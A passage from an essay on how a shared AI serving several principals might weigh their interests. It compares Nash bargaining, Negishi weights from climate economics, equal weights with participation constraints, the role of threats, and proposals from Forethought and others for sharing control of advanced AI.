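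Binmore presents this as a description of how fairness works, not as a set of duties, and he suspects that his critics reject it because they dislike its implications. Even if the description is accurate, it does not show that the weights *should* follow power. It is a warning that fair weights will drift toward power unless something prevents it. Binmore assumes that nothing can, because no outside authority enforces a society's basic rules. A shared AI might become such an authority. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could jointly build an AI-controlled military that would enforce their agreement and otherwise keep order. Both countries would still have to want to sign, but the terms would not need to keep matching the balance of power afterward. If no such enforcer is possible, Binmore's warning still holds.

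### Weights that preserve the existing distribution

Climate economists have already had to choose weights for very unequal parties. Many of their models divide the world into regions and look for the policy with the highest total utility. An extra dollar does more for a poor region than for a rich one, so with equal weights these models recommend moving income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal. To prevent this, many modelers use *Negishi weights*, which take their name from the economist Takashi Negishi. Each region's weight is

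1 / u′(c),

where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar to a person whose consumption is c.

Suppose the North and the South have equal populations and logarithmic utility, with consumption per person of $40,000 and $4,000. An extra dollar then adds ten times as much utility in the South, but the South's weight is a tenth of the North's, so a dollar counts equally in both places in the model. A policy that costs the North $2 billion and saves the South $1 billion would therefore lower the weighted sum of utilities. With equal weights, the policy would raise the sum, because the South's gain in utility is five times the North's loss.

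Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, explains how modelers do this. They first run the model without trade or transfers between regions and record the value of an extra dollar to each region in every period. They then set the weights to the inverses of those values and run the model again. The result takes the existing distribution of income between regions as given.

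Stanton objects that these models treat human welfare as more valuable in richer regions and that technical phrases such as "equalizing the shadow price of capital" hide this from the people who use the results. The models are also inconsistent. They give less weight to a dollar that goes to future generations, partly because they assume those generations will be richer, but they don't apply the same reasoning to rich and poor regions today.

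Keller and colleagues, whom Stanton quotes, accepted that large transfers to poor regions would greatly improve social welfare, but feared that without Negishi weights, climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment." Yang and Nordhaus found that with equal weights, technology transfers in their model became a pretext for redistribution. Alan Manne described the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights". The modelers' concern is sensible, because governments are not going to equalize the world's incomes through a climate treaty, and a model whose solution requires them to do so is little help in deciding how much carbon to cut.

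But this is a point about feasibility, and a model can deal with it by ruling out transfers while keeping equal weights. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) compares the two sets of weights in a model where each region cuts emissions until the last ton costs as much as its carbon price. With Negishi weights, a dollar spent on cutting emissions counts the same everywhere, so the North and South should face the same price. With equal weights, no transfers and logarithmic utility, that dollar reduces welfare ten times as much in the South, so the South's price should be a tenth of the North's. Rich countries would not have to send money to poor ones in either case, but Negishi weights account for governments' unwillingness to make transfers by giving less weight to the welfare of people in poor countries.

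### Equal weights with a right to refuse

A shared AI could keep the two apart in the same way. It would maximize the sum of the principals' utilities with equal weights, but only among policies that meet everyone's *participation constraint*, meaning that nobody does worse than by refusing. If Alice's and Bob's outside options are d₁ and d₂, the problem is to maximize

x + y, subject to x ≥ d₁ and y ≥ d₂.

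On the quarter circle, with Bob's outside option at 0, the results are:

| Alice's outside option | Equal weights with constraints | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 0.5 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.84, 0.54) |
| 0.7 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.90, 0.43) |
| 0.8 | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.93, 0.36) |
| 0.9 | (0.90, 0.44) | (0.97, 0.25) |

If the AI departs from equal weights only to keep Alice from leaving, her bargaining power matters only when her outside option is better than the 0.71 she gets with equal weights. An outside option of 0.5 therefore changes nothing. If her outside option is 0.8, the AI moves along the curve just far enough to keep her, and her implied weight rises to 0.57, compared with 0.72 under Nash's solution.

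Economists who study taxation use a similar structure. Harsanyi objected that Rawls's principle of putting the worst-off first could lead to redistribution so extreme that it might cause a civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues answer that economists have often applied the principle to taxes without getting extreme results, because their models have to account for how people respond to incentives, which limits how much can be taken from the wealthy.

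Alice's strongest complaint is that when her outside option is 0.80, she gains nothing by signing, while Bob's utility rises from 0 to 0.60. She has no reason to negotiate for years, and any small burden or doubt would lead her to refuse. The AI could guarantee her a margin, say 0.85 instead of 0.80, which would reduce Bob's utility to 0.53. But the principals would then have to negotiate the margin, so bargaining power would again affect the outcome.

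The compromise also gives strong principals more reason to become stronger. Once Alice's constraint binds, each increase of 0.01 in her outside option raises her utility by 0.01, compared with about 0.003 under Nash's solution. If her true outside option is 0.7, pretending it is 0.9 raises her utility by 0.19 under the compromise and by 0.06 under Nash's solution. Under the compromise, a weaker state whose constraint is far from binding has no such incentive, and neither do principals who are roughly equal in power.

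Unlike Nash's solution, the compromise also needs an agreed scale. If Bob's units had been half the size, doubling his numbers, equal weights would have given Alice 0.45. Because that is below her outside option of 0.5, the AI would have chosen (0.50, 0.87) on the original scale. Once a stronger state has agreed to equal weights, it may well focus its bargaining on the choice of scale.

Despite these costs, the compromise has an important advantage over both simpler rules. Alice won't walk away from it, as she might from plain equal weights, and Bob doesn't have to accept that she matters more than he does.

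### Whether threats should count

Alice's outside option could mean what she would get if she and Bob left each other alone, or what she would get by attacking him. Under the compromise, some threats already gain her nothing. In the earlier example, Alice had a weapon that could reduce Bob's utility to −1 at no cost to her, and Nash's solution moved from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.87, 0.50). The compromise stays at (0.71, 0.71) because lowering Bob's outside option doesn't raise Alice's.

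Other threats still change the AI's choice. If Bob has an outside option of 0.8, the AI chooses (0.60, 0.80), but if Alice can credibly threaten to destroy that option, the AI goes back to (0.71, 0.71). If Alice could conquer Bob and end up with 0.9, counting conquest as her outside option would lead the AI to choose (0.90, 0.44).

The argument for counting such threats is that they remain even if a treaty doesn't account for them. If Alice would get 0.9 from a war and 0.71 from the treaty, she may choose the war, which could leave Bob with nothing.

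On the other hand, giving in to threats rewards people for making them. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat many animals unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, the world is probably worse by his standards than if she had never existed. Forethought adds that if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, threats that people carry out could destroy most of the future's value while using only a small fraction of its resources. Principals with scruples would also tend to lose out, since they would make fewer threats.

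One way to draw the line is Gauthier's condition, which rules out threats that would leave the other side worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. Forethought lists ways other countries could pressure the United States to join an international project instead of building AGI alone. Countries that make essential chip equipment could refuse to sell it, which should count because it only withdraws cooperation. Cyberattacks and strikes on data centers would fail the test. A harder case is the suggestion that other democracies could build their own AI and threaten to cut corners on safety. They are entitled to build one, but cutting corners would endanger everybody, so that part of the threat should not earn them any weight.

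A treaty could therefore set the weights as though the parties would otherwise leave each other alone, and deal with attacks through inspections and deterrence, as arms control treaties do. If deterrence failed and the only alternative were war, the others might still have to give Alice more, but the treaty could make that concession temporary instead of building it into the AI's objective.

### Proposals for sharing control

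Recent proposals for dividing influence over advanced AI mostly start from power and then limit it. In Forethought's plan for an international project, the United States gets 52 percent of the votes because the plan would not be feasible otherwise. Votes are based on equity, and eight other founding members share 15 percent of it. They are close intelligence partners of the United States or countries essential to making chips. Forethought admits that such a small group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

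The plan restricts this power for the most important decisions, those about the AI's basic goals. Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Decisions about basic goals need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any such decision, but it would need at least five other founders to make one. The weights in the AI's objective would presumably be among its basic goals, so the United States could not set them alone. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions.

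The plan also sets aside 10 percent of the equity for countries that agree not to train frontier models of their own. It divides half of this share equally among those countries and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03 percent of the total equity from the first half. A country with a sixth of their combined population would get another 0.83 percent from the second. The plan thus combines equal standing for states with equal standing for people, but applies them to only a tenth of the equity.

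Buying shares is another way to divide influence. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes letting people and governments around the world invest in a company that develops AGI, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. Different classes of shares could carry the same right to profits but 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, so the benefits could be shared widely while a few parties kept control. A limit per country would restrain the largest states, but people with no money to invest would have no influence.

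*Gradual paths to collective flourishing* concedes that when parties trade, their gains are typically in proportion to what they started with, but suggests that this may be acceptable if everyone's resources keep growing exponentially. If Alice starts with 2 units and Bob with 1, and both double every year, she will always have twice as much as he does, but he will never be more than a year behind her. That is a good answer if Bob cares about his standard of living, but it does not help him if they both want the same island, because Alice can still outbid him.

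Trade between different value systems could also make the starting shares less important. In an example from Forethought, most people want a fairly ordinary utopia, while a smaller group wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted, even if the minority had started with little power. This works because the majority's wishes are easy to satisfy. If both groups always wanted more resources and had incompatible uses for them, they would have little to trade, and what each group got would depend mainly on its starting share.
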